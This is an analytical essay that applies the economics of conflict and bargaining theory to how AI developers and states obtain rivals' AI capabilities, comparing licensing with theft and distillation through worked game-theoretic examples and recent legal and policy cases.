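# Negotiated AI technology transfer and theft: bargaining under the threat of appropriation

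## Agreement and theft as ways to obtain a rival's AI capability

An AI developer that trails a competitor can obtain the competitor's capabilities by agreement, for instance by licensing a model or paying to use it, or it can take them without consent. The economics of conflict studies situations like this, in which parties can produce goods, trade them or seize what others produce. In many of its models, the parties gain by agreeing on a division but keep spending to strengthen their bargaining positions, and under some conditions the agreement collapses. The question for AI is whether agreed transfer (any consensual way of giving a rival the use of a capability) could replace theft, and why such bargains might break down.

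A company such as xAI, which Elon Musk founded as a rival to ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, can build, buy or take AI capability. It can build by hiring researchers, buying chips and training a model from scratch. It can buy by paying OpenAI for access or negotiating a licence. It can take by breaking into OpenAI's systems or getting an insider to carry secrets out. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that Musk acknowledged on the witness stand that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. Musk added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

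OpenAI has also faced accusations. xAI sued it over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly brought to OpenAI. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used such information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. So a firm can be the "leader" (the party with the better technology) in one technique and the "laggard" (the party behind it) in another.

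### What can change hands

The most complete way to obtain a rival's AI capability is to get its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, which is why researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, described them in 2024 as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the owner's computers, and the user only sends requests and receives answers.

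| What changes hands | By agreement | Without consent | Can the owner recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Licence that includes a copy | Intrusion, insider theft | No |
| Hosted access | Subscription or contract | False accounts, proxies | Future use yes, past outputs no |
| Training methods | Joint research | Espionage, careless talk | No |
| Skilled staff | Secondment, open hiring | Hiring someone for the secrets they carry | The person perhaps, the knowledge no |
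| Chips | Sale or rental | Smuggling | Rented chips yes, sold chips with difficulty |

The last column matters most for bargaining. A host can monitor use, limit its rate, update safeguards and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The holder of the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. That argument concerns models released to the public, but it also applies to a private licence. A contract can oblige the buyer to delete the file at the end of the term, but the seller cannot reliably check that every copy is gone.

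Training methods are harder still to keep in one place. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, observe that methods sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. The methods are also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Engineers take much of this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they still have it even if a court forbids them to use it. Attorneys describe trade-secret suits as a tool that companies now use against competitors and former employees, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

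Chips are different because they are physical objects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has for running them. They propose that states track shipments and build location features into the hardware. A state could use these measures to locate a chip, but it would still have to recover it.

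The power to recall AI technology after a transfer may reassure the seller but trouble the buyer. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum forbidding commercial vendors to disable, degrade or modify AI systems that American forces rely on without the government's prior approval. If the US government will not let its domestic suppliers recall systems at their own discretion, a foreign rival is likely to be wary of giving a seller that power.

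### Theft, distillation and lawful learning

Stealing a model's weights means breaking into the developer's systems, or persuading an insider to help, and copying the file. Nobody disputes that this is theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no case had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, though outsiders had breached leading AI companies in other ways.

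Distillation uses a model's outputs to train another model, without access to the first model's weights. In the original technique, a small "student" model was trained on a large "teacher" model's full probability distribution over possible outputs, which carries more information than the right answer alone. Sokhansanj explains that developers now use the term more loosely. They send a strong model many prompts and train their own model on the pairs of prompt and answer, or they use the strong model to grade the weaker one's work. Developers routinely distill their own models to make them smaller and cheaper. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model when the terms of service forbid it.

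The US government treats unauthorized distillation as stealing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, reviews the possible legal grounds and thinks "theft" is the wrong word. Copyright is a poor fit because distillation does not copy the developer's software code and an AI system's outputs have no human author. Patent law covers particular inventions, which a distiller does not reproduce merely by reading answers. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but any customer with an account can see ordinary outputs. The developer could still claim breach of contract. More seriously, some distillers use false identities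 and proxy accounts to get round a ban, which could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American computer-misuse statute.

Other lawyers are less sure about trade secrets. In remarks that appear in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, the trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler said that some scholars argue unauthorised distillation violates the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, but that courts have not explicitly decided the point. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) argues that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and what limits governed that access. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) objects that Washington is inconsistent in defending American labs' training on the world's writing as fair use while condemning Chinese labs' training on American outputs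 as an attack.

Appropriation, as an economic category, is broader than theft in law. It means gaining by taking what others produced rather than producing or buying it. Distilling a model in violation of its terms of use is appropriation, whatever a court might call it, because the distiller pays for answers and uses them to gain a means of competing that the owner had declined to sell.

Learning from published work is not theft. AI developers have all drawn on open research and open-source software, and distillation entered the field through published work by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. This makes it hard to infer theft just because a laggard is catching up. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but that several other factors matter at least as much, both legitimate ones and illegitimate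 ones such as intrusion and insiders. She warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft.

### What the parties are contesting

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with land or chips. Technology is non-rival, so if a laggard copies a leader's weights, the leader can still run its model exactly as before. At first glance, the two therefore have nothing to fight over, and sharing everything would be efficient.

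The benefits of having a technology are partly rival, even though the technology itself isn't. Suppose a leader earns 200 a year as the only seller of some capability. If a second seller offers the same capability, the two split the customers and prices probably fall. Customers gain, and the leader loses income without losing any part of its model. Military advantage is more strictly rival, because it means being stronger than someone else. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI may transform the foundations of both economic and military power. The leader and its rival are therefore contesting the income and power that come from the capability, and the models below apply to AI only to the extent that their "prize" refers to these benefits.

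### The contest success function and a simple game

The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between production and appropriation in 1954, apparently before any other economist, and hardly anyone followed it up for decades. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey the literature that eventually grew up, largely through the work of Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. Its basic tool is the contest success function, a formula that turns each side's arming (spending that improves its position in a conflict) into a chance of winning. The most common version is

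$$p_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two sides' arming and $p_1$ is the first side's chance of winning. The exponent *m* is the effectiveness of conflict: how strongly an advantage in arming raises the chance of winning. A side that outspends its opponent two to one wins with probability 2/3 if *m* = 1, and with probability of about 0.59 if *m* = 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so spending 2 against 1 does as well as spending 200 against 100. (There is a rival formula in which the difference matters instead.) If the parties are indifferent to risk, one can equally read $p_1$ as a share of the prize, which is the more natural reading when the prize is a market.

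Suppose two identical parties contest a prize of 200, with *m* = 1. Each chooses its level of arming, taking the other's as given, and bears the expense whether it wins or loses. The first party's expected payoff is therefore $200\,p_1 - G_1$.

If neither side arms, they split the prize and get 100 each. But either could spend one unit on arming, win for certain and net 199. The best reply to an opponent who spends 1 is to spend about 13. The best reply to 13 is about 38, and to 38 about 49. Spending settles at 50 each, where one more unit of arming adds exactly one unit to expected winnings. Each side then wins half the time, so its expected winnings are 100, or 50 after subtracting what it spent on arming.

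Both would prefer the unarmed split, which is worth twice as much to them, and neither can get there alone. Against an opponent who spends 50, a party that cut its own spending to 40 would net about 48.9, and a party that disarmed completely would get nothing. They could agree to disarm, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that no higher authority exists to enforce the agreement. That is a fair description of the United States and China, and a less fair one of two Californian companies. (Dividing the prize under the threat of conflict, without disarming, is a separate possibility with its own models.)

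For this prize, each side spends 50*m* on arming and nets 100 − 50*m*, for values of *m* up to 1. Waste increases as conflict becomes more effective. At *m* = 0.5, each side spends only 25 and keeps 75. A bigger prize also increases arming. If the prize rises from 200 to 400 with *m* = 1, each side spends 100, though each also nets 100. Spending on AI theft and on protection against it should therefore grow as AI becomes more valuable, even if nothing else changes.

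In a second version of the game, the parties produce the prize instead of contesting one that already exists. Each divides 100 units of resources between arming and production, and the two then contest everything they have produced. With equal productivity and *m* = 1, each again puts 50 into arming, and total output is 100 instead of the 200 they could have produced without arming. If the first party produces four units of output from each unit of resources and the second only one, the first arms with about 42 and the second with about 83, and the second wins two times in three. The first party arms less because each unit it diverts from production would have made four units of output. For AI, this suggests that a laggard may put more effort into taking a leader's capability than the leader puts into protecting it, because the leader's engineers are more productive at other work.

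These numbers are not forecasts, because any value of *m* for AI theft would be a guess. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions in 2006.

### What arming means with AI

For a laggard, arming is spending on the ability to steal: intrusion tools, the recruitment of insiders, networks of false accounts. For a leader it is spending on prevention. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what should come first, and the highest-ranked items included tamper-resistant hardware for weights, systems for sharing intelligence about threats and a national strategy to deter theft. (Some of these researchers work for firms that sell AI security services, which they disclose.)

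Defence against theft may hurt a developer more by slowing its research than by using up its money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for training methods. The lowest two are ordinary good practice. The top two involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and at those levels security conflicts sharply with productivity. This closely matches the second version of the game, because the developer gives up research in order to arm.

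The analogy is loose, partly because soldiers can attack or defend with the same gun, whereas a locked server can't be used to steal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a modified formula that gives one side an advantage at equal spending. If the defender has a three-to-one advantage in the 200-unit game, each side spends 37.5 instead of 50, and the defender nets 112.5 to the attacker's 12.5. So a defensive advantage reduces both sides' spending, at least in this model.

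Recent models of computer security give the two sides different decisions. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first invests in testing and repair, and the attacker sees this before deciding how hard to search for a way in. Enough investment can make a feasible attack not worth attempting. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), more defence can instead strengthen the attacker's incentives, because the attacker's AI works partly by wearing down defences and now has more to wear down. It is an open question which effect would dominate for a developer guarding its weights, and the single quantity *G* in the simple game is not enough to answer it.

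The second difference is that the loser in the game gets nothing, while a leader that suffers a theft still has its model, staff and chips, and can train something better as the stolen copy ages. The leader loses some of its lead, and a thief can cause that loss without taking the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that less ambitious operations could also erase a substantial part of a developer's lead. Sabotage is closer to war as the models describe it. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss states that might degrade a rival's training runs or strike its data centres, which would destroy capability without giving the attacker any.

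## Why rivals settle and still arm in one-period models

In the simple games above, both sides arm and a contest then decides who gets what. Real rivals can also negotiate once they have armed, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this as a two-stage game. Each side first chooses how much to arm without knowing the other's choice. Both then see how much the other has armed and try to agree on how to divide what they have produced. A settlement is a division they agree on while each side could still resort to conflict. If either side refuses, they fight, and the winner takes whatever is left.

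The parties have already spent money on arms by the time they negotiate, and they cannot sign an enforceable contract in advance to limit arming. They can therefore bargain only over how to divide what is in dispute.

### Why both sides would rather settle

Suppose each side has armed with 50 units, joint output is 100, and fighting would destroy half of it, so the surviving fraction *s* is 0.5. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 50, so its threat point, the payoff it expects if bargaining fails, is 25. Neither side loses by settling if it gets at least 25, so they could agree on any division from 25–75 to 75–25. The more a fight would destroy, the wider this range becomes. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, suggests that this is why the severe cost of nuclear war has helped to prevent one.

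Risk aversion can lead rivals to settle even if fighting destroys nothing. Suppose a party values goods by the square root of their quantity, so 100 units are worth 10 to it. If fighting gives it an even chance of getting 100 units or nothing, the fight is worth 5, the same as 25 units for certain. A settlement that gives it 50 units is worth about 7.1, so it would much rather settle than fight.

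The last reason is complementarity, which means that some goods are worth more in combination. A country that conquers land whose people have fled may have more land than it can farm, while the loser has too little land for its people. Dividing the land avoids this waste. Something similar could hold for AI. A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't get the engineers who understand the model or the chips to run it, while a licensee could get the seller's help with both.

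Each side's arms make the settlement enforceable without a court. If one side tried to keep more than its agreed share, the other could still fight with the same arms it used to bargain for its share. The parties therefore stay armed even when they expect to settle. A side that came to the talks unarmed would have a threat point of zero and no way to defend whatever it was promised.

### How much each side arms

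The amount of arming depends on the division rule, which turns threat points into shares. In the production game, two equally productive sides each divide 100 units between arming (*G*₁ and *G*₂) and production, so joint output is 200 − *G*₁ − *G*₂. Let *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.5.

If both sides expect open conflict, the first side's payoff is

$$p_1\,s\,(200 - G_1 - G_2)$$

where $p_1$ is its chance of winning. Suppose both are arming at the same level *G*. One more unit of arming raises a side's chance of winning by *m*/(4*G*), which is worth that much of the whole output. It also reduces output by one unit, of which the side would have expected half. Destruction shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so *s* drops out, and the two balance when

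$$G = \frac{m}{1+m}\times 100 = 50.$$

The sides produce 100 between them, the fight destroys 50, and each expects 25.

Suppose instead that they expect to settle and to divide the output according to their chances of winning. Each side's payoff is the same as before but without the *s*, so the trade-off is unchanged and each side again arms with 50. But now they share the full 100 and get 50 each.

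Under the split-the-surplus rule, each side gets its threat point plus half of what they jointly save by not fighting. If total output is *B*, the threat points are $s p_1 B$ and $s p_2 B$, and the saving is $(1-s)B$. The first side's share of output is therefore

$$s\,p_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s).$$

With arming of 60 against 40, for example, output is 100 and the threat points are 30 and 20. The sides save 50 by not fighting and get 25 each on top, which makes 55 and 45. Dividing by winning chances would have given 60 and 40. An advantage in arms now moves the division only half as far, but a unit of arming still costs a full unit of output. The balance comes at

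$$G = \frac{sm}{1+sm}\times 100 \approx 33.3.$$

| Outcome | Arming per side | Joint output | Destroyed by fighting | Payoff per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Division by winning chances | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Split-the-surplus | 33.3 | 133.3 | 0 | 66.7 |
| No arming, equal split | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

A settlement always saves what a fight would destroy, but it reduces arming only if the division rule gives threats less weight. Even under split-the-surplus, each side puts a third of its resources into arms it never uses. How much the rule helps depends on *s*. If a fight would destroy 90% of output, each side arms with 9.1 and gets 90.9. If a fight would destroy 10%, each side arms with 47.4 and gets 52.6, hardly better than under division by winning chances.

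The comparison with open conflict also depends on who pays for the arms. If the prize is a fixed 200 and the sides arm out of separate funds, destruction reduces what they can win but not what they pay. With *s* = 0.5, each side then spends 25 on arms under both open conflict and split-the-surplus. Each spends 50 under division by winning chances, because a strong position gains more when the prize will survive intact. Both settlements still leave each side better off than fighting, with a net payoff of 75 under split-the-surplus and 50 under division by winning chances, compared with 25 from open conflict. An AI developer that moves researchers from model training to security is closer to the production version, while a tax-funded intelligence agency is closer to the fixed-prize version.

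### Rules that give threats less weight

A more general rule makes each side's share a weighted average of its winning chance and one half:

$$\text{share} = b\,p_1 + (1-b)\,\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The weight *b* measures how much arms affect the division. At *b* = 1, the sides divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, and at *b* = *s* they split the surplus. At *b* = 0, they divide the prize equally regardless of their arms, as in what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society, where a promise is enough. With the fixed prize of 200, each side arms with 50*b* and nets 100 − 50*b*. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, interpret 1 − *b* as the strength of a norm against threats.

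It would seem best to set *b* at zero, but that doesn't always work. If neither side arms, one of them can buy a single gun, refuse to settle and win for certain. It then gets 200*s*, against 100 from the equal split. When fighting destroys at least half the prize, this isn't worth doing. When fighting destroys less, the unarmed settlement unravels, and arms must count for at least

$$b = 1 - 2\sqrt{s(1-s)}.$$

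The minimum is 0.2 for *s* = 0.8 and 0.4 for *s* = 0.9, so each side has to arm with at least 20 to make a surprise attack unprofitable. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, restate this result and stress that two societies can fare very differently because their norms can lead them to spend very different amounts on security. Open conflict is still a possible equilibrium in this game whatever the norm, since a side that expects the other to fight gains nothing by offering to settle.

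Law can also reduce arming. If courts protect 60% of the 200, the sides contest only the remaining 80, and arming falls by 60% under any given norm.

These formulas assume the parties are splitting a fixed sum, in which case the standard symmetric bargaining rules all give the same answer. The rules give different answers when the contested good has diminishing returns. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies two parties who contest land. Each divides its labour between guns and farming, and gains less from each additional field. The paper compares the rules using each party's threat point and its ideal payoff, which is the most it could get if the other party received only its own threat-point payoff.

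Split-the-surplus gives both parties the same gain over their threat points. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, both parties give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for, so its outcome lies between those of the other two rules.

To see how the rules differ, suppose the parties contest 100 fields, and each one's harvest is ten times the square root of the number of fields it holds. A party holding all the fields harvests 100, and one holding half harvests 70.7. With equal arms, each party gets 70.7 under every rule. If one party arms more heavily, so that it would win a fight six times in ten, the threat points become 60 and 40, and the ideal payoffs become about 91.7 and 80.

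| Rule | Better-armed party | Other party | Reward for the extra arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 80.0 | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 77.9 | 62.7 | 7.2 |
| Equal sacrifice | 76.3 | 64.6 | 5.6 |

The values in the last column, which exclude the cost of arms, drive arming. Anbarci and colleagues prove that two identical parties arm most under split-the-surplus and least under equal sacrifice. Their arms cancel out and each party gets half the land under every rule, so both are best off under equal sacrifice. Threats still matter under equal sacrifice, but only indirectly, because a stronger opponent limits the most a party could hope to get.

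The ranking is less secure when the parties differ. In numerical simulations, the same economists found that it held unless the asymmetry was substantial, in which case there might be no rule that both parties preferred. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both. This limitation matters for AI because a leader and a laggard differ by definition. A laggard with little to sell and a strong intelligence service might do better under a rule that rewards threats, and it would then have no reason to accept another.

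Anbarci and colleagues use these results to defend the practice of denouncing threats of force while continuing to arm, which can look hypocritical. Japan's constitution, for example, renounces both the threat and the use of force, yet Japan introduced "self-defence" forces in the 1950s. If such denunciations help maintain a convention that the better-armed side shouldn't get much better terms, they reduce the return on arms and make everyone richer, even though nobody disarms completely. Skaperdas draws a wider point for the study of international relations, where "realists" emphasise military power and "constructivists" emphasise norms. Power only limits the range of acceptable deals, while norms can determine which deal the parties choose within that range, and so how much they spend on arms beforehand.

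It would be easy to overrate how stable such a norm is.

Skaperdas and Vaidya contrast the Iraq war of 1990–91, which the UN Security Council authorised, with the 2003 invasion, which lacked its approval, and they think that post-war international norms have been eroding since. In their model, a weaker norm raises *b* and so increases arming, even if nobody fights.

### When trade makes arms unnecessary

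The parties in these models divide a prize and have no further dealings. If they can also trade afterwards, they lose that trade by fighting. In *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) work out how the prospect of trade affects arming. Two identical countries contest a resource, and each turns its share into a different product. Each can make what it consumes from its own product alone, but it can make more by combining the two. The countries can trade after a settlement, while a war leaves the winner with the whole resource but only its own product.

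The result depends on how easily one product can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is 3, a country with half the resource and a trading partner consumes about 71% of what it would consume with the whole resource and no partner. At 2, it consumes the same amount either way. At 1.5, it consumes twice as much with half the resource and a partner. In that last case, the country doesn't want to take everything, because it would lose the partner that makes its own share more valuable.

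At an elasticity of 2 or below, the equal-sacrifice rule supports unarmed peace. Each country's ideal division already leaves the other enough to trade with, so neither can improve its terms by arming. Split-the-surplus can also support unarmed peace when the elasticity is between 1.5 and 2, but the countries could also end up in an armed settlement. Below 1.5, a country can again profit by arming slightly against an unarmed partner, so only the armed settlement is possible. Under Nash bargaining, where the parties maximise the product of their gains over their threat points, they always arm to some degree.

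This result is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. A leader's AI model and a laggard's do much the same work, so the gains from exchanging them are probably small. The laggard would have to offer something different, such as chips, energy or access to customers. The economic model also assumes that conflict ends trade, but theft often doesn't. A company that distills a rival's model in breach of its terms is a paying customer while it does so. The prospect of losing trade can deter theft only if the leader can detect the theft and cut off the trade.

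### How well the assumptions fit AI

The most important number for AI is probably *s*, and for theft it may be close to 1, since the victim keeps its model. Some value is still lost, because competition between the two sellers may reduce their combined profits, and a victim that discovers the theft may retaliate. Sabotage or strikes on data centres would destroy far more. But if theft is the only threat, the parties save little by avoiding it, and split-the-surplus hardly reduces arming. An agreed transfer would then have to offer the laggard something that theft can't, such as updates, technical help or legal access to customers.

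The models also assume that each side sees the other's arming before they bargain. Missiles are hard to hide, but an undisclosed software flaw is useful to an intruder only while the defender doesn't know about it, and an insider is useful only while the employer trusts them. A laggard that revealed such assets to get better terms would lose them. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that such secrecy can arise even when neither side starts with private information. In a large class of models, states choose to leave each other uncertain about their military capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails when military investment is perfectly transparent. When investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to finish a build-up before its rival notices, and the rival may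 attack first on inconclusive evidence.

In these models, both sides also know the odds of winning a conflict. Suppose instead that each side believes it would win six times in ten. If output is 100 and *s* = 0.9, each wants at least 54, and no division can satisfy both. If *s* = 0.5, each wants only 30, and they could easily agree. So the less a conflict destroys, the less optimism it takes to prevent a settlement. Skaperdas notes that the two sides may hold different beliefs for a long time if their experiences are hard to communicate. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) studies a government that divides resources with an opposing group of uncertain strength. The government offers enough to guarantee peace when the uncertainty is small, but prefers to risk war when it is large. Uncertainty about AI theft is surely large, because as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public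 case of stolen frontier weights from which to estimate the odds.

Indivisibility need not prevent a settlement. Half a file of weights is useless, but a leader can divide access by time, volume or type of use, and money can make up the difference. Skaperdas gives the example of the United States buying Louisiana and Alaska instead of fighting for them. Indivisibility leads to war only if the parties lack the money for such a deal or if no amount would be enough. A company will usually sell at a high enough price, but a government that wants to be ahead militarily may not, because two rivals can't both be ahead. Skaperdas adds that increasing returns have the same effect as indivisibility. If the whole is worth more than twice as much as half of it, each side may prefer to gamble on getting all of it. This could apply to AI if a small lead grows into a large one.

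Finally, the models have only two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas point out that more contenders mean more total arming for the same prize. In the game where the parties divide a fixed prize of 200 according to their chances of winning a fight, two parties spend a total of 100 on arms, and four spend 150. Unarmed peace also becomes harder to sustain. With two parties, a fight has to destroy half the prize to deter a surprise attack, but with four it has to destroy three quarters, because each party gives up only a quarter of the prize by breaking the peace. AI has several leading developers and many laggards, and a deal with one laggard doesn't stop the others from stealing.

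Each side also includes people and organisations with different aims. Skaperdas leaves internal politics out of his analysis, though he acknowledges that it may matter. An American developer might want to sell access that its government wants to withhold. A foreign company might honour a licence while its country's intelligence service keeps trying to copy the weights, and an employee who sells secrets isn't a party to any settlement.

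### A norm against threats that nobody can see

In the models, a norm against threats works through the terms of the deal. An AI leader could set the price of access by a formula, such as one based on the buyer's revenue or usage, and refuse better terms to buyers it suspects of being good at theft. A laggard would then gain nothing in bargaining by building up its ability to steal. Secrecy might help, because a laggard can't demand a discount for a capability it won't reveal.

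But the laggard might still want the capability in order to use it. In the two-stage game, a party openly either settles or fights. A secret thief can do both, by signing the licence and taking its agreed share while also copying the weights, and the leader may go on supplying it for years. A rule that gives threats no weight would not prevent this, since the thief never makes a threat. The parties would need a separate norm against theft. Skaperdas and Vaidya expect norms of restraint to hold more easily in small groups whose members can punish one another. The leading AI developers are a small group, but they would also need a way to detect thefts in order to punish them.

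Talks may not be enough either, and could make matters worse. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) model talks that make peace more likely for any given level of arms. Because the talks make disputes less dangerous, states arm more readily, and war becomes more likely overall. They also identify a form of third-party mediation that avoids this by brokering peace while keeping arming to a minimum. In negotiations over AI, a mediator would face the same difficulty as the parties, because it would have to learn about capabilities that their owners can't reveal without weakening them.

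## Why valuing later shares can raise arming

The parties in the one-period models divide a prize once and have no later disputes to consider. Real rivals usually meet again, and the best-known theory of repeated dealings suggests that this should help them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1984 that self-interested parties can cooperate without a court if each answers a breach in kind. Under "tit-for-tat", for example, a party cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Two states might leave each other's satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it shoots one down.

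Such threats influence a party only if it cares about later payoffs. The weight it gives later payoffs is called the shadow of the future, *d*. At *d* = 0.5, a gain next year counts half as much as the same gain now, and a gain in two years counts a quarter as much.

Suppose two parties contest a new prize of 200 every year, with *m* = 1. If neither arms, each gets 100 a year. A party that breaks the peace by buying a single gun takes almost 200 this year, but from then on both sides spend 50 a year on arms and net 50. Keeping the peace is worth 100/(1 − *d*), while breaking it is worth 200 + 50*d*/(1 − *d*). At *d* = 0.5, peace is worth 200 and breaking it 250, so the party breaks it. At *d* = 0.9, peace is worth 1,000 and breaking it 650, so the party keeps it. Peace holds when *d* is at least 2/3. More effective weapons make peace easier to sustain because they make the armed rivalry worse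 for both parties. If *m* falls to 0.5, the punishment is milder and peace requires a *d* of at least 0.8.

This calculation assumes that the outcome in one year does not change the size of the prize or the parties' strength in the next. Economists and political scientists have found that patience can instead increase arming when one year's outcome affects the parties' later positions.

### When today's share becomes tomorrow's resources

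Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, analysed a conflict that extends over time, in which a party's share today adds to its resources tomorrow. They found that the parties waste more when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster, when they start with more resources and when conflict is more effective.

A small change to the single-prize game shows how this can happen, although it is only an illustration and not their model. Suppose each unit a party wins today yields *g* more units tomorrow, which it keeps without another contest. The first party's expected payoff is then

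$$200\,p_1(1+gd) - G_1,$$

and each side arms with 50*m*(1 + *gd*). If a unit won today yields one more tomorrow and *d* = 0.5, the prize is effectively worth 300, and arming rises from 50 to 75.

| Prize today | *d* | *g* | *m* | Arming per side | Net payoff per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
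| 400 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 112.5 |

Patience increases the amount these parties waste on arming, but it doesn't make them poorer, because they also expect future income. With *d* = 0.5, two unarmed parties would get 150 each, so arming reduces each party's payoff by 75 instead of 50.

Growth can therefore help or harm cooperation. If the yearly prize grows by 20% regardless of who wins it, parties with *d* = 0.6 behave as if *d* were 0.72, which is enough to sustain the unarmed peace in the earlier example. If the growth goes to whoever won the last round, both sides have another reason to arm.

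The political scientist Robert Powell found a similar effect of patience in 1993. In his model, two states repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. A patient state has more to gain from permanently conquering its rival, so the rival needs more arms to deter it.

Neither model lets the parties settle. Settlement would reduce the effect but not remove it. In the illustration, if the parties split the surplus and a fight would destroy half the prize and whatever that half would have yielded, arming rises from 25 to 37.5 as *d* goes from 0 to 0.5. This is the same proportional increase as before.

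### When victory ends the need to arm

Patience can also lead the parties to refuse to settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas first made this argument in 2000, using the production game, and later restated it for the single prize. There are two periods, each with a prize of 200. In each period, the parties arm and then either split the surplus or fight. As before, they can't sign a binding contract about arms. If they fight in the first period, the fraction *s* of each prize survives. The loser is out of the game, so the winner takes what is left of the second prize without arming.

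To find out what the parties will do in the first period, one has to start with the second. If they have settled once, the second period is the familiar one-period game. Each side arms with 50*sm* and keeps 100 − 50*sm*. Settling in the first period is therefore worth

$$100 + d(100 - 50sm).$$

Fighting gives each side an even chance of winning 200*s* now and 200*s* later, which is worth 100*s*(1 + *d*). (Both sides have already paid for their first-period arms, so that cost is the same either way.) The parties prefer to fight if

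$$s > \frac{1+d}{1+d+dm/2}.$$

Let *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.85. At *d* = 0.5 the threshold is 0.857, just above *s*, so the parties settle, because settling is worth 128.75 and fighting is worth 127.5. At *d* = 1 the threshold falls to 0.80, below *s*, so they fight, because fighting is worth 170 and settling is worth 157.5.

Fighting destroys 15% of both prizes, an average loss of 30 for each side at *d* = 1. Settling avoids this loss, but each side then spends 42.5 on arms in the second period. The more a party values the second period, the more that spending matters to it, so a patient party would rather fight now to avoid it.

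When conflict is more effective, the parties arm more, so victory would save them more arming and fighting becomes more attractive. With *m* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.923 at *d* = 0.5 and 0.889 at *d* = 1. If fighting destroys nothing, the parties always prefer it, however little they value the future. In this two-period game, they always settle if fighting destroys more than a fifth of the prizes, but a longer horizon has a similar effect to a higher *d*.

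Expecting a fight also makes the parties arm more beforehand. At *d* = 1, each side would spend 85 in the first period, twice what it would spend if only one prize were at stake. Nobody in this model is mistaken about the odds or about the other side's intentions. (Economists have since tested its prediction about patience in the laboratory.)

The argument depends heavily on what happens to the loser. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that, with a suitable production technology, the loser can survive as long as it has far fewer resources than the winner. But if the loser recovered completely, fighting would not reduce the need to arm later. At *d* = 1 and *s* = 0.85, fighting would then be worth about 134, less than the 157.5 from settling.

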